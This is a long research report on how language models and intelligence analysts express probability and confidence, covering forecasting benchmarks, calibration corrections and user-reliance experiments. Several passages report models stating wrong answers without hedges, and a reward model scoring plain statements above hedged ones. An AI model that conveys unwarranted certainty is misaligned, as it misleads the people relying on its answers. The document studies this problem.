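Yang and colleagues argue that asking for a single probability is part of the problem, because one number can't distinguish a known even chance from ignorance, as with the coin and the two unknown boxers discussed earlier. They use imprecise probabilities, an established branch of statistics in which a person or model gives a lower and an upper probability. The prompt defines the lower as the smallest probability the model considers plausible and the upper as the largest it considers defensible.

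For one claim, the width of the range (upper minus lower) measures the model's uncertainty about its own probability. For a question with several possible answers, Yang and colleagues use an upper limit:

uncertainty about the probabilities ≤ 1 − sum of the lower probabilities

If a model gives heads and tails 49 to 51 percent each, the lower bounds sum to 0.98, and the result is 1 − 0.98, or 0.02. If it gives each of two boxers 20 to 80 percent, the result is 0.60. The midpoint is 50 percent in both cases.

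To test whether models use the ranges sensibly, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini puzzles in which it had to infer a rule for scrambling letters from examples. They made the answer less certain by randomly changing some letters to lower case, and made the rule easier to learn by adding examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and gave narrower ranges, but its single stated confidence did not improve correspondingly. Adding random noise barely changed the width of the ranges, which is appropriate because the noise did not reduce the model's knowledge of the rule.

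The gains were smaller on ordinary questions. On three sets of questions with one right answer, the width of Gemini 2.5 Pro's range separated right answers from wrong ones better than its single stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79 against 0.67 to 0.73. The two measures were practically equal for GPT-5. Asking for a range takes about as much compute as asking for a single number.

### Ranges and analytic confidence

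A probability range resembles the agencies' two ratings because its position shows likelihood and its width shows how much the estimate might change with better information. The width is close to what the UK government defines as analytic confidence. An American analyst could describe a range of 55 to 80 percent as "likely" with low confidence and a range of 66 to 70 percent as "likely" with high confidence.

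Ranges also handle the overlap between likelihood and confidence better than two separate ratings do. The National Intelligence University called it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with low confidence. Ranges make that pairing impossible, because a range within 95 to 99 percent can't be more than four points wide. A range near the middle of the scale can still be narrow or wide.

The width of a model's range differs from an analyst's confidence rating in what it is based on. Analysts are supposed to base their ratings on their sources and reasoning. Yang and colleagues' prompt mentions neither, so a model could give a narrow range because the same false claim appeared often in its training text. An agency could ask the model to list and grade its sources first, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether that would change the ranges.

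Their definitions also fit forecasts badly. They separate uncertainty that no model could remove from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, and treat a question with only one correct answer as having none of the first kind. "Will the Soviet bloc invade Yugoslavia this year?" has only one correct answer, but in March 1951 nobody could have known it for sure, however good their sources. The experiments used ambiguous questions, puzzles and facts, so they don't show how wide a model's range should be for an event that hasn't happened.

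A range could also be based on how closely repeated runs agree. Yang and colleagues asked the same model five times and took the lowest and highest probabilities. Kent's 1951 survey of his Board produced a range of 20 to 80 percent in much the same way, although his colleagues disagreed at least partly about the meaning of a phrase. As with matching answers, a narrow range across runs of one model is only weak confirmation of the estimate.

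Outcomes can only partly check a probability range. Of many claims given 60 to 80 percent, between 60 and 80 percent should prove true, but a model that always answers "0 to 100 percent" passes this test every time, so a useful score would also have to penalize wide ranges. Yang and colleagues instead checked whether wide ranges went with wrong answers, which treats width as a second measure of likelihood. To use width as a stand-in for analytic confidence, an agency would need to know whether estimates with wide ranges change more when new reporting arrives, which requires asking the model for the same judgment before and after the reporting.

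## Forecasts by analysts and models checked against events

A forecast is the closest public counterpart to an intelligence judgment. The forecaster weighs incomplete evidence before anyone knows the answer, and later events show whether the claim was true.

Waiting for events to happen before scoring forecasts is slow, so developers often backtest their systems by asking about past events while limiting the system to information from before them. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes companies that give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun the same questions with different instructions. A backtest is valid only if neither the model's training text nor its search results mention the outcome. Otherwise, it measures recall. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, avoids this problem by asking only about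 events that haven't happened yet.

Few questions can be scored because their outcomes must be known first, and adding forecasters doesn't help much. Even a tournament with a million forecasts is a small test if it has only 50 questions, because one surprising election result makes thousands of forecasts wrong at once.

Tournaments consist mostly of plain forecasts, worded precisely enough that each question can be settled. Intelligence agencies make a wider range of judgments. Of 3,881 judgments in one set of Canadian intelligence reports, 60 percent were plain forecasts, 15 percent were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely") and 25 percent explained a past or current event.

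### Canadian intelligence forecasts from 2005 to 2011

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked forecasts from nearly seven years of reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts put figures out of ten beside their probability words, a practice Barnes had promoted.

The analysts converted the words to numbers themselves, so nobody had to guess afterwards what they had meant. They used nine values out of ten: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10. In one forecast, it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. About 16 percent of the forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to convert.

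Two experts from outside the division then determined what had happened. They agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both coded. For about a fifth of the forecasts with figures, they couldn't clearly tell whether the event had occurred, usually because the wording was too loose. After these and a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

The average Brier score was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. Imperfect calibration worsened the analysts' score by 0.016, and separating events that happened from events that didn't improved it by 0.182 (0.240 + 0.016 − 0.182 = 0.074). The AUROC was 0.94, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.91.

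Excluding vague forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, but their Brier score remained good in two separate checks. Mandel and Barnes first treated every forecast without a figure as 50 percent, which worsened the score to 0.097. In the other check, they added the forecasts with unclear outcomes and gave those outcomes partial values, which worsened it to 0.090.

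*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, found no support for the idea that easy questions were the main reason for the good results. It scored the 2,013 forecasts that had a probability word it could convert to a number, and again found very good calibration and discrimination. The forecasts in the reports' key judgments were as good as the rest.

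### Underconfident analysts

The analysts' errors in calibration were mostly in one direction. They were underconfident, so events they called probable happened more often than their figures implied, and events they called improbable happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this with a formula that makes a forecast f more extreme:

corrected forecast = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

The formula raises the odds to the power a, and 2.2 fitted the data best. A forecast of 7.5 out of ten means odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92 percent. Similarly, 6 out of ten becomes 71 percent and 9 out of ten becomes 99 percent. The correction cut the typical distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 points to 4.2.

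The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Mandel and Barnes measured it on the same forecasts they had used to choose the value of *a*. They also warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records. If an agency corrected its forecasts, a customer who had already learned to read its "likely" as "very likely" would correct them a second time.

Part of the underconfidence may come from the numbers attached to the words. The unit gave "almost certain" a value of 9 out of 10, and its scale had nothing between that and complete certainty. If these forecasts came true about 99 percent of the time, as the fitted curve implies, they would count as underconfident on the Canadian scale but fall within the 95 to 99 percent range that Directive 203 gives the same words. But the scale cannot explain the underconfidence at 7.5 out of 10, since the analysts could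 have chosen 9.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical customers. Analysts were more underconfident about harder forecasts and those that mattered more to policy, which fits this explanation. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that volunteers in a US-funded tournament, who faced no such customers, were slightly overconfident (*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

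### What rounding to a scale costs

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used the same tournament to measure how much accuracy is lost when forecasters are limited to seven terms. They analysed 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They moved each percentage to the middle of the matching term's range and compared the Brier scores before and after.

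A forecast of 81 percent is "very likely" on the US scale, so it is rounded to the middle of that range, 87.5 percent.

| Outcome | Brier score at 81% | Brier score at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| The event does not happen | 0.656 | 0.766 |
| Average, if such events happen 81% of the time | 0.154 | 0.158 |

Rounding improves the score when the event happens and worsens it when it doesn't. Over many such forecasts, the average gets worse by 0.004, or about 3 percent. In general, if events happen with probability p and the rounded forecast is r, then

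expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The second term is the accuracy lost by rounding. It is zero if the forecast was in the middle of the range, and it grows with the square of the distance from the middle. But the formula assumes that the forecast was well calibrated. For an overconfident forecaster, rounding can improve the average score by pulling extreme forecasts back towards 50 percent.

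The next table gives the average loss in the tournament. Each year the organisers identified the top 2 percent of forecasters as superforecasters. The last two columns stand for reports that state only a confidence level (low, moderate or high) or use only a phrase such as "we judge".

| Group | Brier score with percentages | US scale | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
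| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% worse | 3.3% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% worse | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

Rounding forecasts to the US scale makes most forecasters very slightly less accurate. Superforecasters lose more because they make finer distinctions, especially near 0 and 100 percent. With seven equal ranges, a forecast of 2 percent becomes about 7 percent, which raises its expected Brier score by about 13 percent. On the US scale it becomes 3 percent, which raises the score by about half a percent. The narrow ranges at the ends of the US scale therefore preserve most of the information in the best forecasters' estimates.

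The largest percentages in the table exaggerate the practical harm. Superforecasters' scores were close to zero on many questions, so a small absolute loss could be a very large percentage. Their median loss was 1.7 percent on the US scale and 142 percent with two ranges.

Ordinary forecasters were a little too extreme. When the probability scale was divided into seven equal ranges, rounding those of their forecasts that fell below 14 percent or above 86 percent improved the median score by 0.5 percent but worsened the average. Rounding worsened superforecasters' scores in every part of the scale.

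Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many levels of probability forecasters could use before further precision stopped helping. The average was 6.1 levels per question, and 42 percent of questions supported more than seven. The average superforecaster could use about 11. An hour of training in probability and working in a team were associated with being able to use more levels, but education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting accuracy. This weakens the argument that only the "mathematicians" among analysts could make use of percentages.

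The tournament didn't ask anyone to forecast in words. The calculation assumes that readers take each term to mean the middle of its official range, and real readers often don't. Suppose an analyst means 32.5 percent, the middle of the US range for "unlikely", and a reader takes the word to mean 16 percent, the average that Mosteller and Youtz found. Rounding doesn't affect the score here, but the misreading makes the reader's expected score about 12 percent worse, far more than most forecasters lost by rounding to the US scale.

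### Models on ForecastBench

In 2024, the typical member of the public forecast better than any language model on ForecastBench. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the public had fallen to 22nd place by October 2025, but superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These scores can't be compared with the Canadian analysts' 0.074, because the questions were different.

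By July 2026, the gap between language models and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which led the three, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

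The benchmark has two kinds of questions. Software generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often require judgment about a single event. In May, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above them on market questions.

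The AI systems were indistinguishable from the superforecasters in these tests, but the results don't rule out a modest human lead. A test of whether Cassi's system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems gave 0.14 to 0.16. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a July post by Lightning Rod Labs, which builds forecasting models, still listed the superforecasters first overall.

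The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to adjust the scores for how hard each set of questions was, and it says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, counts only 57 resolved market questions in the superforecasters' score. Together, these carry as much weight as 521 dataset questions. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

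Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps a machine. It also quotes a forecaster who pointed out that if enough systems enter, one will beat the human mark by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in whether machines outperform them, but both objections are sound.

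A system can get a good Brier score on prediction market questions by looking up the public market price and repeating it. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, used 25 rounds of ForecastBench to test whether models add information to that price. In actively traded markets they added almost nothing, and this hadn't changed after two years of larger models. Superforecasters added much more, but the evidence for them comes from a single round. Vaticinus sells forecasting services, so independent replication would be useful.

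There is some evidence that AI systems can do more than copy market prices. FutureSearch, a company whose AI system bets when its forecasts differ from market prices, had gained 6 percent on a $100,000 portfolio in about three months, according to the Hindustan Times. One portfolio could easily have gained that much over one summer by luck. Intelligence agencies need forecasts that don't rely on market prices, because a question about a secret weapons programme usually has none.

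### Models against Metaculus forecasters

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison by having professional forecasters and AI systems, called bots, answer the same questions in the same season. It scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second, and Metaculus found no clear sign of improvement. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer.

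Wilson (2026) reported for Metaculus, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the summer result had a p-value of 0.935. The score and p-value imply a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction. Either the professionals or the bots may therefore still have a modest real lead, but a gap of 20 points is no longer plausible. Professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking. Combining more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

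The Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, is open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

Winning the spring cup is a milestone, but it doesn't prove that the winner is the best forecaster. The cup had only about 50 questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that luck plays a large part in any forecasting contest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The consistent improvement across ForecastBench, the cup and the matches against professionals is better evidence than any one of them.

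Most of these systems combine several models, search widely and sometimes use data that isn't freely available. An analyst who types a question into an ordinary chatbot may therefore not get the same accuracy, although Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts ordinary models only about six months behind the specialised ones.

The same article reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told the blog that models were probably still worse at these than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how models compared with the average intelligent person. This weakness affects intelligence work directly, because conditional judgments made up 15 percent of the Canadian reports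 and may be the most useful kind for a minister choosing between policies.

### Whether models lean towards 50 percent or the extremes

The headline results don't show whether the models are too cautious or too confident. The Forecasting Research Institute's July post gives ranks and p-values but no calibration curve, which would plot how often events happened at each stated probability. Two systems can have the same Brier score even if they err in opposite directions.

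There is weak evidence that language models are overconfident forecasters. The forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* was overconfident, but it is much smaller than the leading systems. The Preseen forecaster describes AI agents as "sometimes too confident in their reasoning", and adds that human forecasters are too.

A third clue comes from the way developers correct the forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that uses Platt scaling, a standard correction fitted to past forecasts:

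corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

The Canadian correction is the special case where b is zero and a is 2.2, which pushes forecasts away from 50 percent. A value of a below 1 pulls them towards 50 percent. The paper warns that a single correction for all questions can shrink well-calibrated extreme forecasts too much, which suggests that the fitted value of a was below 1 and that the raw forecasts were too extreme on average. The system therefore uses a different b for each source of questions. It beat the leading ForecastBench methods on 400 questions, but this was a backtest, so answers may have leaked.

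If this pattern holds for stronger systems, models and Canadian analysts err in opposite directions, so applying the analysts' correction to a model would make its forecasts worse. An agency would also need to refit a model's correction for each new version, since developers may change how confident the model sounds.

### Forecasts in words

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments score numerical probabilities, so their results don't show how accurate a model would be if it forecast with probability words. *Agentic Forecasting* comes closer to testing this, because its system updates beliefs expressed in language as it gathers evidence. Its final forecasts are still numbers, since Platt scaling and Brier scoring require them.

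A test of a model's verbal estimates could follow the Canadian example. The model would choose a term from an official scale for each open question and also give a percentage. Once the outcomes were known, researchers would score the middle of each term's range and compare the result with the score for the percentages. A model that used the scale correctly should lose about as much accuracy as the people in the rounding study, under 1 percent for an ordinary forecaster and perhaps 6 percent for one as good as a superforecaster. A much larger loss would show that the model chose its words badly, even if its probabilities were sound.

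## How people respond to the confidence a model expresses

A well-calibrated forecast helps readers only if they give it about the right weight. Most readers can't see a model's internal confidence or its past record, so they have to judge an answer largely from its wording. Researchers study this by showing people a model's answers with different expressions of confidence. Some ask people for the probability that each answer is right, then calculate each person's calibration and discrimination as they would a model's. Others record whether people rely on the answer, look it up themselves, or change their own answer to match it. These experiments also measure whether people believe what they read, while experiments on human-written probability words mostly asked what a word meant.

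### How far users overestimate accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people in the United States estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini were correct. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

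The table compares these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Model and measure | Internal confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
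| GPT-4o mini: calibration error | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini: AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered 55 and 50 percent of their questions correctly. Adding users' calibration error to each model's accuracy, as for the Qwen3 models, gives upper limits of about 81 and 79 percent for users' average estimates. Most of the error on these questions came from overestimation, so the true averages were probably not far below those limits. The evidence of overestimation is weaker for GPT-4o mini, where users' calibration error was only about 2 points higher than the model's.

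Users may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of internal confidence, which made them harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85 percent of a larger trivia sample correctly but only 63 percent of the selected questions. A user who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here even if no explanation had misled them. This can't be the whole cause, because the selection hardly changed PaLM 2's accuracy (51 percent on the full set), and PaLM 2's users had the largest calibration error.

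### Explanation length and matched wording

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models rewrite their explanations to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words.

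Users' estimates followed the wording for all three models. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, too small a difference to count as evidence that length affected users' ability to do this. A page of reasoning may therefore make a model's assessment look better founded than a single sentence would.

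The last column of the table comes from a simulation, because no participant used a system that matched its wording to its internal confidence. The researchers set two confidence thresholds for each model to determine the matching wording. For GPT-3.5, it was "not sure" up to 65 percent, "somewhat sure" from there to 75 percent, and "sure" above 75 percent. They then kept only the estimates from participants who had happened to see the matching wording for a given question.

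This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 20.3 points and AUROC was 0.65, both still better than with the ordinary explanations.

Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence improved participants' estimates of accuracy but not their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82 percent of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. The wording didn't improve their choices because a warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. A reader who can check other sources could gain more from the warning.

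### Experiments on hedges in 2024

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 404 people to test whether hedges change what people do. When a system's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

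Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects than first-person ones, and these effects were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the two kinds of hedge differ, since one result can reach significance while a similar one narrowly misses it. If the difference is real, it matters for agencies, because official terms are usually impersonal, as in "it is unlikely that".

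Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. An imaginary AI agent called Marvin began its replies with phrases the researchers had collected from real models, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Participants chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later. They saw only the opening phrase, so their own knowledge and the answer couldn't affect the choice.

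Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90 percent of the time after an emphatic phrase or a plain statement such as "The answer is", and looked up the answer about 90 percent of the time after a hedge. They took the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, which is a problem when models rarely hedge. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67 percent of the time but hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses. At least 59 percent of its responses were therefore both wrong and unhedged.

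In a longer version of the game, participants saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each choice whether it had been right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 people for each of three groups and excluded the worst-scoring fifth as likely spammers.

| Marvin's behaviour | Right choices while the wording was unreliable | Right choices in later rounds |
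|---|---|---|
| Wording always matched accuracy | – | 97% (all rounds) |
| Five wrong answers sounded certain | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers sounded doubtful | 66% | 98% |

The unreliable wording appeared only in the first 20 rounds. Participants who had seen Marvin hedge too much recovered fully, but those who had seen the overconfident version were still making more mistakes 30 rounds later.

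Zhou and colleagues call the second group overreliant because, in the first 20 rounds, it relied on 81 percent of the emphatic answers when only 66 percent were right. But under the game's scoring, relying on an emphatic answer earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking up the answer earned zero. Anyone who couldn't tell which emphatic answers were wrong would have done best by relying on all of them. The slow recovery is therefore better evidence of harm than the 81 percent reliance rate.

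### Confidence attributed to machines

People also infer confidence from things other than words. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 506 participants after exclusions. In most of them, participants watched another person or a machine make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed in each, from 0 to 100. The person and the machine performed equally well and responded equally fast, so any general difference in the ratings had to come from whether participants were told they were watching a person or a machine.

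| Task and label | Average rating, machine | Average rating, person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, "robot" with human-like timing | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a faint pattern, "robot" with fast, regular timing | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a faint pattern, "computer algorithm" | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

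Participants rated faster choices as more confident when they could see differences in speed, and they generally gave higher ratings to correct choices. In the first experiment, speed affected ratings of the robot slightly more than ratings of the person. The gap between ratings of the machine and the person was largest early on and shrank as participants watched more choices, which suggests that they started with a belief about machines and partly corrected it.

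Another experiment tested that explanation. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. Both were then right 65 percent of the time, but participants still rated the previously better one as more confident (59 against 55). The emotion task, which showed no overall gap, also fits this explanation if people don't expect machines to read faces better than humans do.

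People can see a machine as confident even when they think it is wrong, so these ratings don't directly show how much they would rely on it. The advice experiment measured reliance by letting participants change a choice after seeing advice from a person or an algorithm. When the advice contradicted their choice, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if it came from the algorithm.

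None of these agents was a language model, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy. Speed would be a poor cue to a chatbot's confidence, because the delay depends on the length of the answer and how busy the servers are. A user who took the longer delay of reasoning mode as hesitation would trust its answers less, even though they are often better.

### Misreading a word and trusting a wrong answer

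A reader can end up with the wrong probability even if the model's estimate is sound. Suppose a model estimates a 21 percent chance that a drug will cause a side effect and calls it "unlikely", which would fit the higher values that models give such words. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 16 percent, the human norm, expects 160 of 1,000 patients to have the side effect, but about 210 will. If the reader would refuse the drug at any risk above 20 percent, the misreading changes the decision.

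Many readers would instead overestimate the risk, because people disagree so widely about what "unlikely" means. Severity also affects how people interpret such words. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. If "unlikely" works the same way, readers who underestimate the risk may do so by less when the side effect is serious.

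Trusting a wrong answer is a separate error. If r is the probability the reader infers, m is the model's estimate and f is how often such events really happen, then

r − f = (r − m) + (m − f)

The first bracket is the error from the wording, and the second is the error in the model's judgment.

| Case | r | m | f | Wording error | Judgment error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader misreads a sound estimate | 16% | 21% | 21% | −5 | 0 | −5 |
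| Reader correctly understands a bad estimate | 5% | 5% | 21% | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| The errors cancel | 16% | 21% | 16% | −5 | +5 | 0 |

Printing "21%" beside the word would fix the first case, but printing "5%" would not help in the second. In the last case, printing the number would make the reader's estimate worse.

The strongest recent evidence on trusting wrong answers comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a preprint of five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films and chose questions that the AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

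IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports the preprint's main figures. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult AI declined 6 percent. In a replication, the shares were 44 and 3 percent. Accuracy fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. According to the preprint's abstract, confidence nearly doubled, but Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, told IBM that it rose by a factor of 2.5.

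Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people consult the AI less and decline to answer more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The effect also occurred when the advice appeared on screen unrequested. Because the questions were chosen to make the model fail, the experiments don't show whether AI makes people more or less accurate in ordinary use, but they do show that people can understand an answer fully and still be misled by it.

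### Whether more hedging helps

People in Zhou and colleagues' game treated unhedged answers as certain, and people were more accurate when Kim and colleagues added hedges. Both results suggest that models should hedge more. Hedging may also protect trust in the long run. Ulmer and colleagues review studies of human speakers in which confident people were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while people who had hedged lost less trust.

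The objection is that readers will learn to ignore hedges that appear everywhere. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the reader scores points as in the Marvin game. If the model hedges 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, relying on a hedged answer loses 0.2 points on average, so the reader should look those up. If it hedges 90 answers, including 19 of the wrong ones, relying on a hedged answer gains 0.58 points on average, so it is sensible to ignore the hedges.

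Some evidence supports this objection. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, hedges appeared regardless of the model's internal confidence, and users' AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 to 0.60 for ordinary explanations. AUROC improved only when the hedges matched the model's internal confidence. Over-hedging also hurt participants in the Marvin game, who made the right choice only 66 percent of the time while right answers sounded doubtful, though they lost points by relying too much on the hedges.

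Only the group that had seen Marvin give wrong answers emphatically began to disregard its hedges. These participants relied on 9 percent of its hedged answers, compared with 3 percent in the comparison group, although every hedged answer was wrong. The change and the group were both small, and 50 rounds are too few to show how someone would respond after reading hedged answers every day for a year. For now, the evidence for placing hedges where the model is less sure is stronger than the evidence for adding more hedges.

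Users' preferences can make chatbots less likely to hedge. Zhou and colleagues examined public datasets of preferred and rejected answers, which developers use to train chatbots. Raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. A reward model, which scores answers during training, magnified this preference, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

### Few, if any, analysts among the participants

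These five studies involved about 4,500 people, and none specifically recruited intelligence analysts. Steyvers and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Colombatto and Fleming all used Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay. By contrast, the studies of human-written probabilities by Friedman and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues included officials and analysts.

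Analysts might be better at resisting a fluent wrong answer, because they can check it against other reporting and have to defend their judgments. Having to defend them might make analysts more careful, as penalties did for the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study. However, Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it, though self-rated knowledge of exam subjects is a poor stand-in for years of practice at weighing sources.

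## Tests on intelligence material and the rules agencies apply

Analysts work from long reports that mix relevant facts with background. A few studies come closer to this work than exam questions do by testing models on threat reports, on data analysis for a client who wants a particular answer, and on drafting intelligence reports. They mostly measured what the models extracted or concluded, not which probability words the models chose.

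### Hacking campaigns in 350 reports

Cyber threat intelligence is the study of who attacks computer systems and how. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 published reports about campaigns by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and 2020. The reports average about 3,000 words. Precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) was 76 percent on the full reports, compared with 83 to 89 percent in earlier studies that used passages of 18 to 106 words. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a report on one campaign often mentions other groups and older attacks, which a model can mistake for the answer.

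In the extraction task, the model read a report and identified the group responsible, the campaign (the group plus a start date), the software vulnerabilities it exploited and its method of attack. In the generation task, the model received only a group's name and a short description, and had to supply facts such as its country and goals from memory.

The table shows how well GPT-4o extracted items when given no worked examples or further training. Recall is the share of the correct items that the model found. The last column gives the Brier score of someone who assigned every item a probability equal to the model's overall precision.

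| Item | Precision | Recall | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 87% | 87% | 16 points | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Campaign | 72% | 72% | 25 points | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Vulnerability | 67% | 87% | 28 points | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Attack method | 53% | 75% | 13 points | 0.46 | 0.25 |

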